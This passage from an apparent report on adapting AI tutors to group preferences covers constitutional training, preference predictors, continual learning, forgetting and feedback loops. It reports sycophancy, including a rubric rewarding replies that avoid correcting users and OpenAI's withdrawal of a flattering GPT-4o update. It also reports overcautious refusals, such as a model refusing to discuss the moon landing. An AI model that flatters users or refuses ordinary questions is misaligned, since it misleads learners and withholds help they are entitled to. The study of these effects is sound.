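Adapters of this kind also require access to the model's weights, which many companies don't give. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) avoids the need for a large model's weights by pairing the model with several small community models. The paper uses six, all copies of Mistral-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each one writes a comment on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways. For Overton pluralism, it summarises them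 all. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its reply on it. For distributional pluralism, it calculates the probability of each answer given each comment, then averages the results, weighted by each community's share of the population. This last method requires the large model's answer probabilities as well as its text.

With ChatGPT as the large model, the system predicted the most common survey answer of US demographic groups 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. But when Suh and colleagues tested how well it matched the full distribution of answers, its error was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every answer equal probability. The training texts may partly explain this, because six political corpora contain little direct information about how, for example, people in different regions answer surveys.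 A developer can add a missing community by training one more small model, but every question then requires one more comment. Six communities already require at least seven model runs for each reply.

### Predicting a group's preferences from a few answers

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a much smaller model to predict a group's preferences. Suppose 40 other districts have already asked their parents the same 100 questions about tutoring. The language model first converts each question, together with one possible answer, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each district, the embedding is paired with a score, which is the share of the district's parents who chose that answer.

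The software then picks a district at random and divides its questions into two parts. The predictor receives the embeddings for both parts but the scores for only one, and predicts the missing scores. The software compares these predictions with the real scores, adjusts the predictor's weights, and moves on to another district. The size of the parts varies each time, so the predictor learns to work from both few and many examples. It also learns which preferences tend to go together, perhaps that parents who want worked solutions also want longer explanations. A new district can then supply 15 answered questions and get predictions for the rest without further training. The predictor is designed so that the order of the 15 doesn't affect its predictions.

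This approach, called GPO, used 15 or 20 examples from each new group. On two sets of opinion surveys, it beat the next-best method by 7.1% for US demographic groups and 8.4% for countries. One strong alternative, which trained the language model itself to learn from examples in the same way, took about 4.7 times as long to train. Putting the examples in an ordinary prompt made the model match the group's opinions less closely than giving it no information about the group. The base models were Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, both from 2023, and newer models might do better with such prompts.

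The method needs only a few questions, but it needs many people to answer them. Each example is the distribution of a group's answers to a national survey question, and may summarise hundreds of responses. If only six Somali-speaking parents answer, their 15 examples will be as unreliable as any other estimate based on six people. The new groups in the tests had also answered the same surveys as the training groups, so predictions might be worse for a district whose parents differ from those elsewhere.

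The predictor scores replies but doesn't write them. The tutor could draft five replies and send the one with the highest score, or a developer could use the predictor as a reward model for further training. Zhao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how well the predictor would choose between explanations of fractions.

### Training on a publicly written constitution

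Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles, and a model does most of the judging that people do in RLHF. The model first drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle, and revises it. In a later stage, a grader model reads two replies and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a preference model, whose scores guide the language model's training. Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution the company used for its Claude models in 2023.

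*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) replaced that constitution with one from the public. Anthropic and CIP recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently discussed or read about generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter were confused. The filter may have excluded a large part of the public, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, according to a Pew survey cited in the paper.

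Participants voted on rules for a chatbot in a modified version of Polis, which let them add their own rules only after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP's moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't meet, such as for the AI to report illegal activity.

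The software found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they weren't sure the training would work with a constitution of a very different length. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). The public constitution therefore doesn't address some questions that divided people. For example, it omits both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

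Three people merged similar statements, and the team turned each result into an instruction for the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution placed more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

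The team trained one model on each constitution and called the models Public and Standard. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time. The team used the same data, settings and random seeds for both, so they differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |

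The constitutions made no real difference to these abilities. The BBQ test measures whether a model relies on a stereotype when a question gives too little information to answer. The Public model was less biased in all nine of the test's categories. The reduction was especially large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic's account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), calls the overall difference in bias clear but small.

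Human raters also compared the models for harmlessness, and the scores were 0 for Public and 22 for Standard. A gap of 22 points means one model won about 53% of comparisons. It's unclear which model the raters judged safer, because the paper labels the scores "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text. Anthropic's account reports no significant difference.

On OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans' opinions than the Standard model's, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial AI, which doesn't answer surveys the way people do. The district should expect a similar gap, because a tutor that follows parents' wishes for how it behaves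 could still score badly on a test of whether it shares their opinions on homework.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence, while the Standard model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues chose such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how common those differences are. They also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

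Training was difficult. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with "I apologize, upon further reflection my previous responses were inappropriate and harmful". The training data gave far more weight to harmlessness than to helpfulness, and the team had to rebalance it. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to use the same training questions for both constitutions, because some of the public's principles may have had little bearing on any of those questions. For instance, an AI tutor couldn't learn when to tell a teacher if no training question involved a child who was repeatedly stuck. The researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors.

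*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The cutoff was stricter than majority rule, since a majority couldn't impose a principle that the other opinion group rejected. But neither group could add a principle that only its own members wanted, so the same rule would keep group B's worked solutions out of the district's constitution.

### What has followed the 2023 experiment

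Huang and colleagues believed theirs was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme also funded experiments in collective decisions about model behaviour. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), those projects faced frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants, and difficulty combining opinions on polarising issues. CIP's later work put the constitution in the prompt, so communities don't have to train a model, which even Anthropic found hard.

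Other developers have looked for principles that already have public authority. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Initiative trained its model Apertus on principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses existing laws as the principles against which a model criticises and revises its replies. The district could start from its published homework policy, which an elected board may already have approved, but a policy written for teachers might not cover what a tutor should do at nine in the evening.

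*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes involving the public in repeated rounds of drafting, testing, criticism and revision for national AI models. Testing between rounds would address a weakness of the 2023 experiment, in which participants voted on general rules without seeing how a model behaved under them. A parent who supports the rule "be encouraging" might reword it after seeing the tutor praise a wrong answer.

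### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning using 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. GPT-4o used comments from 2024 to write example questions with each community's answers, along with 5,552 multiple-choice questions. It also produced the answer key from the comments, without seeing the communities' names.

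The best of the 13 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, got around 65% right, compared with 81% for human experts. The 65% is much higher than the best score of 40% for picking a community's favourite comment on CommunityBench, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote questions that the paired communities would answer differently. The human figure isn't strictly comparable, because the experts, four volunteers who knew Reddit, chose between two answers while the models chose among four. The body of the paper also gives the 81% as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so the experts' raw agreement with the answer key was probably higher.

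Most models did better when the prompt included 12 examples on the same topic as the question than when the examples were on other topics. Two Claude models did best when the prompt gave only the community's name, possibly because they already knew a lot about the forums. Scores also varied widely by subject and model. On abortion, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters got 81% right and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion got 28%.

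Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned five of the smaller models on each community's examples. They reported exact scores for three:

| Model | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 55.5% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 34.0% | 37.7% |

Fine-tuning and prompting gave similar results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 200 to 500 training examples for each community were too few. The comparison also favoured prompting, because the prompted model had 12 relevant examples in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model relied on what it had learned in training.

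Fine-tuning did better than prompting in other studies. In Suh and colleagues' tests, trained models beat every prompt, and density-guided response optimisation also beat prompting. Zhao and colleagues found that even fine-tuning separately for each group, with 15 or 20 examples, matched survey answers better than prompting did.

The amount of data can't fully explain these results, since fine-tuning did better with 15 examples in one study and worse with hundreds in another. The kind of answer probably matters too. A capable model can infer from a few examples which answer a community prefers, but it may be worse at estimating accurate percentages from them. The models also differed. Zhao and colleagues' 2023 models couldn't make good use of examples in a prompt, while most of those in STEER-BENCH could, and larger models were generally better at it. If that trend has continued, prompting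 a 2026 model should compare better with fine-tuning than these results suggest, though none of the experiments tested one.

### Small datasets and side effects

A model overfits when it learns the particular examples in its training data instead of the preference behind them. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each group on 15 or 20 examples. This did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and they suspect overfitting was the reason. Having many votes doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting. If all 300 parents in group B compare the same 20 pairs of replies, the district has 6,000 votes but only 20 pairs for the tutor to learn from. The tutor might learn that parents like solutions to fraction problems and still give only hints in geometry.

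The district would get more from asking each parent about different questions, even if each question got fewer votes. It should also test the tutor on subjects missing from the training data. If the tutor predicts parents' choices 95% of the time on fraction questions it was trained on but only 60% of the time on geometry, a subject missing from its training data, it has probably overfitted. The developer can then stop training earlier, use a lower rank, or collect a wider range of questions.

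Fine-tuning a model on a group's preferences can also have unwanted side effects. The two constitutions in the 2023 experiment left the models' maths and general knowledge intact but changed which questions they refused. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that constitutional training can make a model less helpful, and cites a case in which a small model, Llama 3 8B, deteriorated after training on model-generated text. Zhao and colleagues caution that following a group's preferences could make a model less helpful or more harmful if those preferences conflict with its earlier training. Adaptation can also change how readily a model agrees with users, as described earlier.

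The district should therefore give the tutor the same tests before and after training. These could include 200 maths problems, 50 harmless questions it ought to answer, and 50 conversations in which a child insists on a wrong answer. The district should test each adapter separately, because training on group A's preferences may cause different side effects from training on group B's.

Training also makes it harder for parents to withdraw. Kumar and colleagues point out that people often delete their Reddit comments, but a model trained on those comments may have no way to unlearn them. If a parent withdraws a comment, the district can delete it from a prompt in seconds. If the district has trained an adapter on the comment, it would have to train a new one without that parent's data, though this takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

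### When to prompt and when to train

The district has a few hundred comments, two groups and preferences that may change after a term of use, so it should start with a prompt. It can keep the parents' choices between replies as test data, and consider training an adapter if the prompted tutor repeatedly fails on them. It can also use both, with an adapter for settled habits, such as explaining a mistake first, and a prompt for rules that change, such as giving only hints before exams.

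| Situation | Better starting point | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred examples and a capable model | Prompt with examples on the same topic | On STEER-BENCH, this beat fine-tuning for the larger models with exact scores |
| A very small model that makes poor use of examples | Fine-tune | The 3-billion-weight Llama model improved with training |
| Tens of thousands of survey results from many groups | Train one model with the group's description | Suh and colleagues matched the spread of answers better than any prompt they tried |
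| Many groups with only a few answered questions each | Train a shared predictor | GPO adapted to a new group with 15 or 20 examples |
| A closed model whose weights the district can't change | Prompt, or add community models | Neither changes the large model's weights |
| Preferences that change often, or members who may withdraw | Prompt | Someone can edit or delete the text immediately |
| A long prompt and thousands of questions a day | Consider an adapter | The model no longer has to process the same long text for every reply |
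| A habit that returns despite clear instructions | Train an adapter, then retest accuracy and refusals | Training can change the habit itself, but may change others too |
| Nobody available to run tests after training | Prompt | Side effects of training may go unnoticed, while anyone can read a prompt and remove it |

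## Keeping the agent current through continual learning

The school district launches its tutor in September, based on what 1,000 parents said they wanted. By January some parents have changed their minds, some families have moved away, and children are asking for help with essays, which no statement in the vote covered. Each change needs a different update.

### Opinions, members and questions

Preference drift is a change in what the same people want. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it for a single user, whose true preferences the agent can't see. The agent keeps a written estimate of them, which can be wrong because the agent never learned a preference or because the preference has since changed.

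A group's preferences can also change because its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 150 parents leave over the summer, 120 from group A and 30 from group B. Another 150 arrive, and 60 of them want hints only while 90 want worked solutions. Group A falls from 700 to 640 and group B grows from 300 to 360, although every parent who stayed wants the same as before. A district that compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that parents had lost faith in hints.

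Individual preferences can also drift without changing the totals. If 50 parents move from group A to group B and 50 move the other way, the group summary is still accurate, but any record of individual parents' preferences is now wrong for 100 of them.

A group needs to vote again when its agent faces a kind of question the earlier vote didn't cover. For example, a parent who objects to worked solutions in maths may be happy for an AI tutor to rewrite a clumsy sentence, so a vote for "hints first" in maths may not reflect what parents want for essays.

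To tell these changes apart, the district could ask the same parents about the same statements again, count the newcomers separately, and add statements about essays. Some parents will answer differently for no lasting reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes models trained on people's answers to moral questions and tested on their later answers. The models performed worse over time in three of four settings for the participants in this analysis. The district could estimate how often parents switch sides for no lasting reason by repeating a few statements after one week. If 8% switch within a week and 10% within a term, most of the switching is probably noise, and the summary can stay as it is.

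### Where to store an update

The district can store an update in the group summary, in an external memory that the tutor searches, or in the model's weights.

| Place | What triggers an update | What the district rewrites | How it tests the update | How it undoes the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group summary | A new vote, or a change in school policy | A few sentences of the prompt | Runs the same homework questions with the old and new text | Restores the old text |
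| External memory | A comment, correction or withdrawal | One entry | Checks that the tutor finds and follows the entry, and that related entries still work | Restores the earlier entry |
| Weights | Many new comparisons, and a habit that prompts don't fix | An adapter | Tests the new habit, the old habits and general skills | Reloads the earlier adapter |

Rules that apply to everyone are best put in the summary, where parents can read them and object. A memory suits details that arrive every week, such as a teacher's note that her class now draws fractions as slices of a circle. Training is still best kept for settled habits.

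If the district uses more than one of these methods, an update to one can conflict with the others. For example, an adapter trained in September to withhold solutions may keep the agent from giving them after the district revises its summary in January to require them. The district should record where it has stored each rule.

### AI PERSONA's editable profile

An external memory needs a procedure for deciding what to rewrite. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *AI PERSONA*, designed one for individual users. Each user has a profile made of named fields and their values, covering demographics, personality, habits and preferences. The software puts the profile into the prompt. The update rule is:

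new value = f(old value, recent conversations)

Here f is a language model instructed to revise the profile. Suppose the "help when stuck" field in one parent's profile is set to "hints only". She then tells the tutor, "We tried hints for a month and he just gives up. Show him the steps." At the next update, the model reads the old value and the conversation, and might change the value to "one hint, then the full steps". The next session starts with the revised profile.

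The software can wait for several conversations before revising anything. Wang and colleagues tested different intervals on 200 invented users, with GPT-4o as the chatbot, a simulated user to talk to it and a language model as judge:

| What the chatbot had | Personalisation score | Similarity to the true profile | Utterances needed to satisfy the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 7.35 | – | 2.24 |
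| Similar past conversations | 7.48 | – | 2.89 |
| Profile revised after every session | 7.59 | 5.88 | 1.98 |
| Profile revised after every 3 sessions | 7.63 | 6.07 | 1.81 |
| Profile revised after every 5 sessions | 7.59 | 5.23 | 2.15 |
| The true profile | 7.78 | – | 1.78 |

Revising every three sessions worked best, though it led in personalisation by only 0.04 points. The chatbot was slower to satisfy users when it retrieved past conversations than when it had no information, because an old conversation sometimes led it to misread the current request. The district's tutor could make the same mistake if it retrieved a parent's comment from an earlier dispute.

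The test compared each learned profile with a single true profile, so it is better evidence that the method can learn a stable preference than that it can detect a change in preference.

The update rule also causes a problem when many people share a profile. For one user, the latest statement should usually replace the earlier one. In a shared profile, the mother who wants to see the steps would overwrite what 640 other parents had asked for, until the next parent complained. A group's entry therefore needs to hold counts and a source, and only a new count should change it:

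> When a child is stuck, 640 parents want hints only and 360 want a worked solution, according to the vote of 12 January. The earlier entry, from the vote of 8 September, was 700 and 300.

The district could still use a language model to propose changes. For example, if ten parents mention essays in a month, the model could draft a statement about essays for the next vote.

### Learning new preferences in the weights

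*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that updates a model's weights from its conversations with a user. On 256 test prompts, the model kept a user's earlier preferences as it learned new ones. These preferences concerned different aspects of a reply and could all be followed at once, as "be brief" and "use metric units" can. When preferences conflict, as "hints only" and "show the solution" do, a model that learns one has to stop following the other.

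Sometimes an update is meant to remove an old behaviour. If parents drop the rule about hints before exams, the tutor should stop following it but still tell the teacher when a child keeps getting stuck. The district needs to list which behaviours should change and which should stay, and have tests for both.

The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) calls continual preference alignment "relatively underexplored" and describes two methods. One, CPPO, adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback by weighting training examples differently to balance learning new preferences against keeping old behaviour. The other works out the best behaviour for each task and uses it to restrain later training.

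AI PERSONA, SDPO and the framework that defines preference drift all adapt to one user at a time. They provide no evidence on what happens when 1,000 people with conflicting preferences update the same agent term after term, or on whether the agent reflects a minority's preferences as well after the fifth update as after the first.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a model's performance on earlier tasks after it trains on new data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the usual explanation that training on a new task can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on. An AI tutor later trained on essays could get worse at fractions or stop giving a hint first.

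The size of the loss varies a lot. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier measurements, including a drop of about 2% on the MMLU test of general knowledge when preference tuning followed supervised fine-tuning, and one of about 10% in a study of repeated fine-tuning. It also cites work suggesting that the model may keep the old ability but become worse at recognising when to use it.

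The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier training data with the new data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a language model can write its own replay data. They trained a tiny model on four tasks in a row: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned each new one. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the old tasks, and mixed these into the new training data, which eliminated the forgetting.

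Replay combines well with a penalty on change. Training then minimises:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × (change in predictions on the replayed text)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' predictions, and a larger λ penalizes change more heavily. Marek and colleagues used this penalty while teaching a 1-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote passages resembling its original training data. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model or from another project's public dataset. Training on the public dataset without the penalty increased forgetting.

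Larger projects use replay too. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included its original training data and new replies from the unmodified model. The developers could target the new replies at abilities they wanted the model to keep, such as chat and reasoning.

The district would have to filter its replay data. Replaying September's conversations would preserve the tutor's habit of giving hints, but also teach it any September rule that parents have since rejected. Even with self-generated replay, the model might still reproduce withdrawn comments it had learned from.

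Replay is less effective when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained small models on mostly English text and then taught them Spanish. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 could learn it only by losing some English. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, so a small tutor on a school laptop might forget more than a larger one.

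Separate adapters are another way to avoid the problem. The district could train one adapter for maths and another for essays, since adapters take up little storage, and the essay training would leave the maths adapter untouched. But the software would have to choose the right adapter for each question, and anything the tutor learned about encouraging a child in maths would be missing when it helped with essays. Using an adapter doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematical text, low-rank adaptation learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

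### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement training

Training a model on its own outputs may also reduce forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses replies that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning uses replies the model has just written, which researchers call on-policy data.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which compares several of the model's answers to the same question, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

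| Model and trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | Reinforcement gain | Reinforcement drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
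| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the on-policy data. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had little effect in most cases. With supervised training, the model also forgot much less when it wrote fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. Having the starting model write the examples only once wasn't enough.

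Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a related explanation in *RL's Razor*. They found that a model forgot more the further its answers on the new task moved from its original ones, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. In the image experiment, supervised training on examples built to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship didn't always hold in their tests. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-weight model's internal circuits but learned the new task more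 slowly.

In a newer paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. They repeated several of these experiments with different training settings. The two that matter most are the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples the model sees before each change. On a tool-use task, lowering both reduced the score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved 9 points on the old ones. For the Llama model trained on general knowledge, the case with the largest drop in the table, they found supervised training settings that matched reinforcement learning's gain with almost no forgetting.

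Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and reported that it reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same performance on the new task. The smaller batches may explain the different outcomes, since they let the model learn over more small steps.

On-policy training kept some advantage over ordinary supervised training when Joshi and colleagues tuned both for gain and retention. Their on-policy method was self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own replies, guided by a copy that has seen the example answer. The two methods performed similarly on science and tool use. On US bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while ordinary training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of settings, which would suit a district that can run only a few trials.

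Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with correct answers, using models from 2024 with 14 billion weights or fewer. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to preference tuning with methods such as DPO. The district can't learn from these experiments how much of group B's preferences a tutor would lose while learning group A's.

Joshi and colleagues measured nine kinds of ability, but three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful requests, led them to choose the same settings as all nine. This suggests that a short test could be enough. Most of the declines in ability appeared when models had to write something, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so the district should make its tutor write full explanations in the test. It can't rely on training statistics to warn it of forgetting, because neither the training loss nor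 the size of the weight changes distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

### When the agent shapes the feedback

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from accurate feedback if it has influenced the people giving that feedback. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models this influence by treating a user's new opinion as a mixture of their old opinion and the content the system recommends. Suppose a parent's support for worked solutions is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, the tutor behaves like someone whose support is 30, and each month the parent moves a tenth of the way towards the tutor. The parent's support falls to 57 after one month and to about 40 after ten. The next survey would count this parent as an opponent of worked solutions, and the district would take that as confirmation that its tutor was right.

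The parent may have changed their mind for a good reason, such as a child who is doing well with hints. The district could ask parents why they changed their minds and compare them with parents whose children rarely use the tutor.

The same work describes a feedback loop caused by missing data. If a platform collects data only on items it has shown, it has no data on whether users would have liked the others. In a simulation, the data came to represent one group after very few steps but took much longer to represent the other. Similarly, if the tutor rarely shows worked solutions, the parents in group B have few of them to rate. The district could collect more ratings by offering worked solutions for one week a term to families who agree. Some feedback loops are helpful. In another version of the simulation, accurate new information about users' interests gradually corrected an error in the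 system's record of the second group.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that language models learn people's opinions and repeat them to other people, which strengthens those opinions. Personalising a model doesn't prevent this, because it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. An agent tailored to a group would presumably create a medium-sized one, shared by the whole group.

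*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such a loop for groups. The researchers trained two copies of each model, one on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican audience. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the differences on average followed the audiences' politics.

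With a smaller Qwen model, raising the number of users who answered each question from 10 to 50 increased the disagreement from 21% to 33%, even though opinions stayed the same. Mixing in feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement, from 32% with separate audiences to 17% with an even mixture and 4% with fully shared feedback. Pooling all feedback would defeat the purpose of a group-tailored tutor, but the district could pool feedback on matters unrelated to the group, such as whether an explanation of fractions is clear.

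The users in these experiments were synthetic, built from survey results, and the tests of volume and pooling used one run per condition. With gentler training, the gap for the larger Qwen model and Mistral was only 3% to 4%. Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models over time, and the models diverged more under some assumptions but not others. The researchers haven't shown that real users would react to the differences the training produced.

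### When 40 parents send most of the feedback

Frequent users have more influence if the district counts messages instead of people. Suppose the district receives 1,000 messages about worked solutions in one term. Forty parents send 20 each, which makes up 80% of the total. Another 200 send one each, and 760 send none.

Of the 40 active parents, 30 want worked solutions and 10 want hints only. The 200 occasional writers split like the original vote, with 60 for solutions and 140 for hints.

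| Counting rule | For worked solutions | For hints only | Share for solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 600 + 60 = 660 | 200 + 140 = 340 | 66% |
| At most three per parent | 90 + 60 = 150 | 30 + 140 = 170 | 47% |
| One per parent | 30 + 60 = 90 | 10 + 140 = 150 | 38% |

Without a cap on messages, 30 active parents would cause the tutor to start showing worked solutions to everyone. A cap of one message per parent reverses the result, with 38% in favor of worked solutions, but it can't correct for who chooses to write. The active parents are 17% of those who wrote but only 4% of all parents, so 38% is still too high an estimate for all parents if the silent ones are like the occasional writers.

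The district could ask a random sample of the 760 silent parents. If 72 out of 100 want hints only, that suggests about 547 of the 760 do. Adding the 150 who wrote in gives 697 out of 1,000, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The September split would still hold, so the main rule should stay.

The cap should apply to preferences but not to reports of faults. If an active parent reports 20 different wrong answers from the tutor, the district has 20 errors to fix. The 660 messages may also contain details that the count leaves out. For instance, most of the complaints may be about children who were still getting hints after five attempts, a problem the district could fix without taking either group's side.

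### Feedback that rewards agreement

Even with a fair count, parents and children may reward the tutor for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is unjustified agreement, such as telling a child that 4/10 is right because she insists. A common explanation is that people prefer flattering replies and models learn this from preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found this explanation too simple.

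The Meta researchers examined three datasets of human choices between replies. They used a language model to score how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap |
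|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the replies most often agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made false claims about morality or relationships, people preferred the reply that agreed more by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and the reply that agreed less by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

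Community Alignment comes from the five-country study by Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to collect a wide range of values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how each project asked for judgments. Chatbot Arena's users vote for whichever reply they like, while people asked to think about values may judge differently. The types of conversation also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, the possible effect of wording gives the district a reason to ask parents "Which reply would help a child learn more?" instead of "Which reply do you like?" The researchers examined the choices but didn't train a model on them, so the gaps don't show how sycophantic a model trained on each dataset would become.

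The researchers trained a model using rubrics, with a language model as judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write the rubrics. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rubrics emphasised these values and 36.9% when they discouraged them. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. A district that asks a model to turn "be supportive" into a rubric should read the result before training on it.

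Personal profiles had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and the effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The added agreement is a risk for memories like AI PERSONA's, which become more detailed with each update. The profiles described invented individuals, so the effect of a group summary is unknown. The district could measure it by testing the tutor on the same false claims with and without the summary.

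### Versions and rollback

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. The district should expect to withdraw an update at some point too, and can do so quickly only if it has kept the earlier version.

A complete version includes the summary, the memory, any adapter, the name of the base model, the votes behind each rule and the test results. The base model matters because an old summary or adapter may not work properly with a new model. If the supplier plans to retire a model, the district should test the replacement while it can still go back to the old one.

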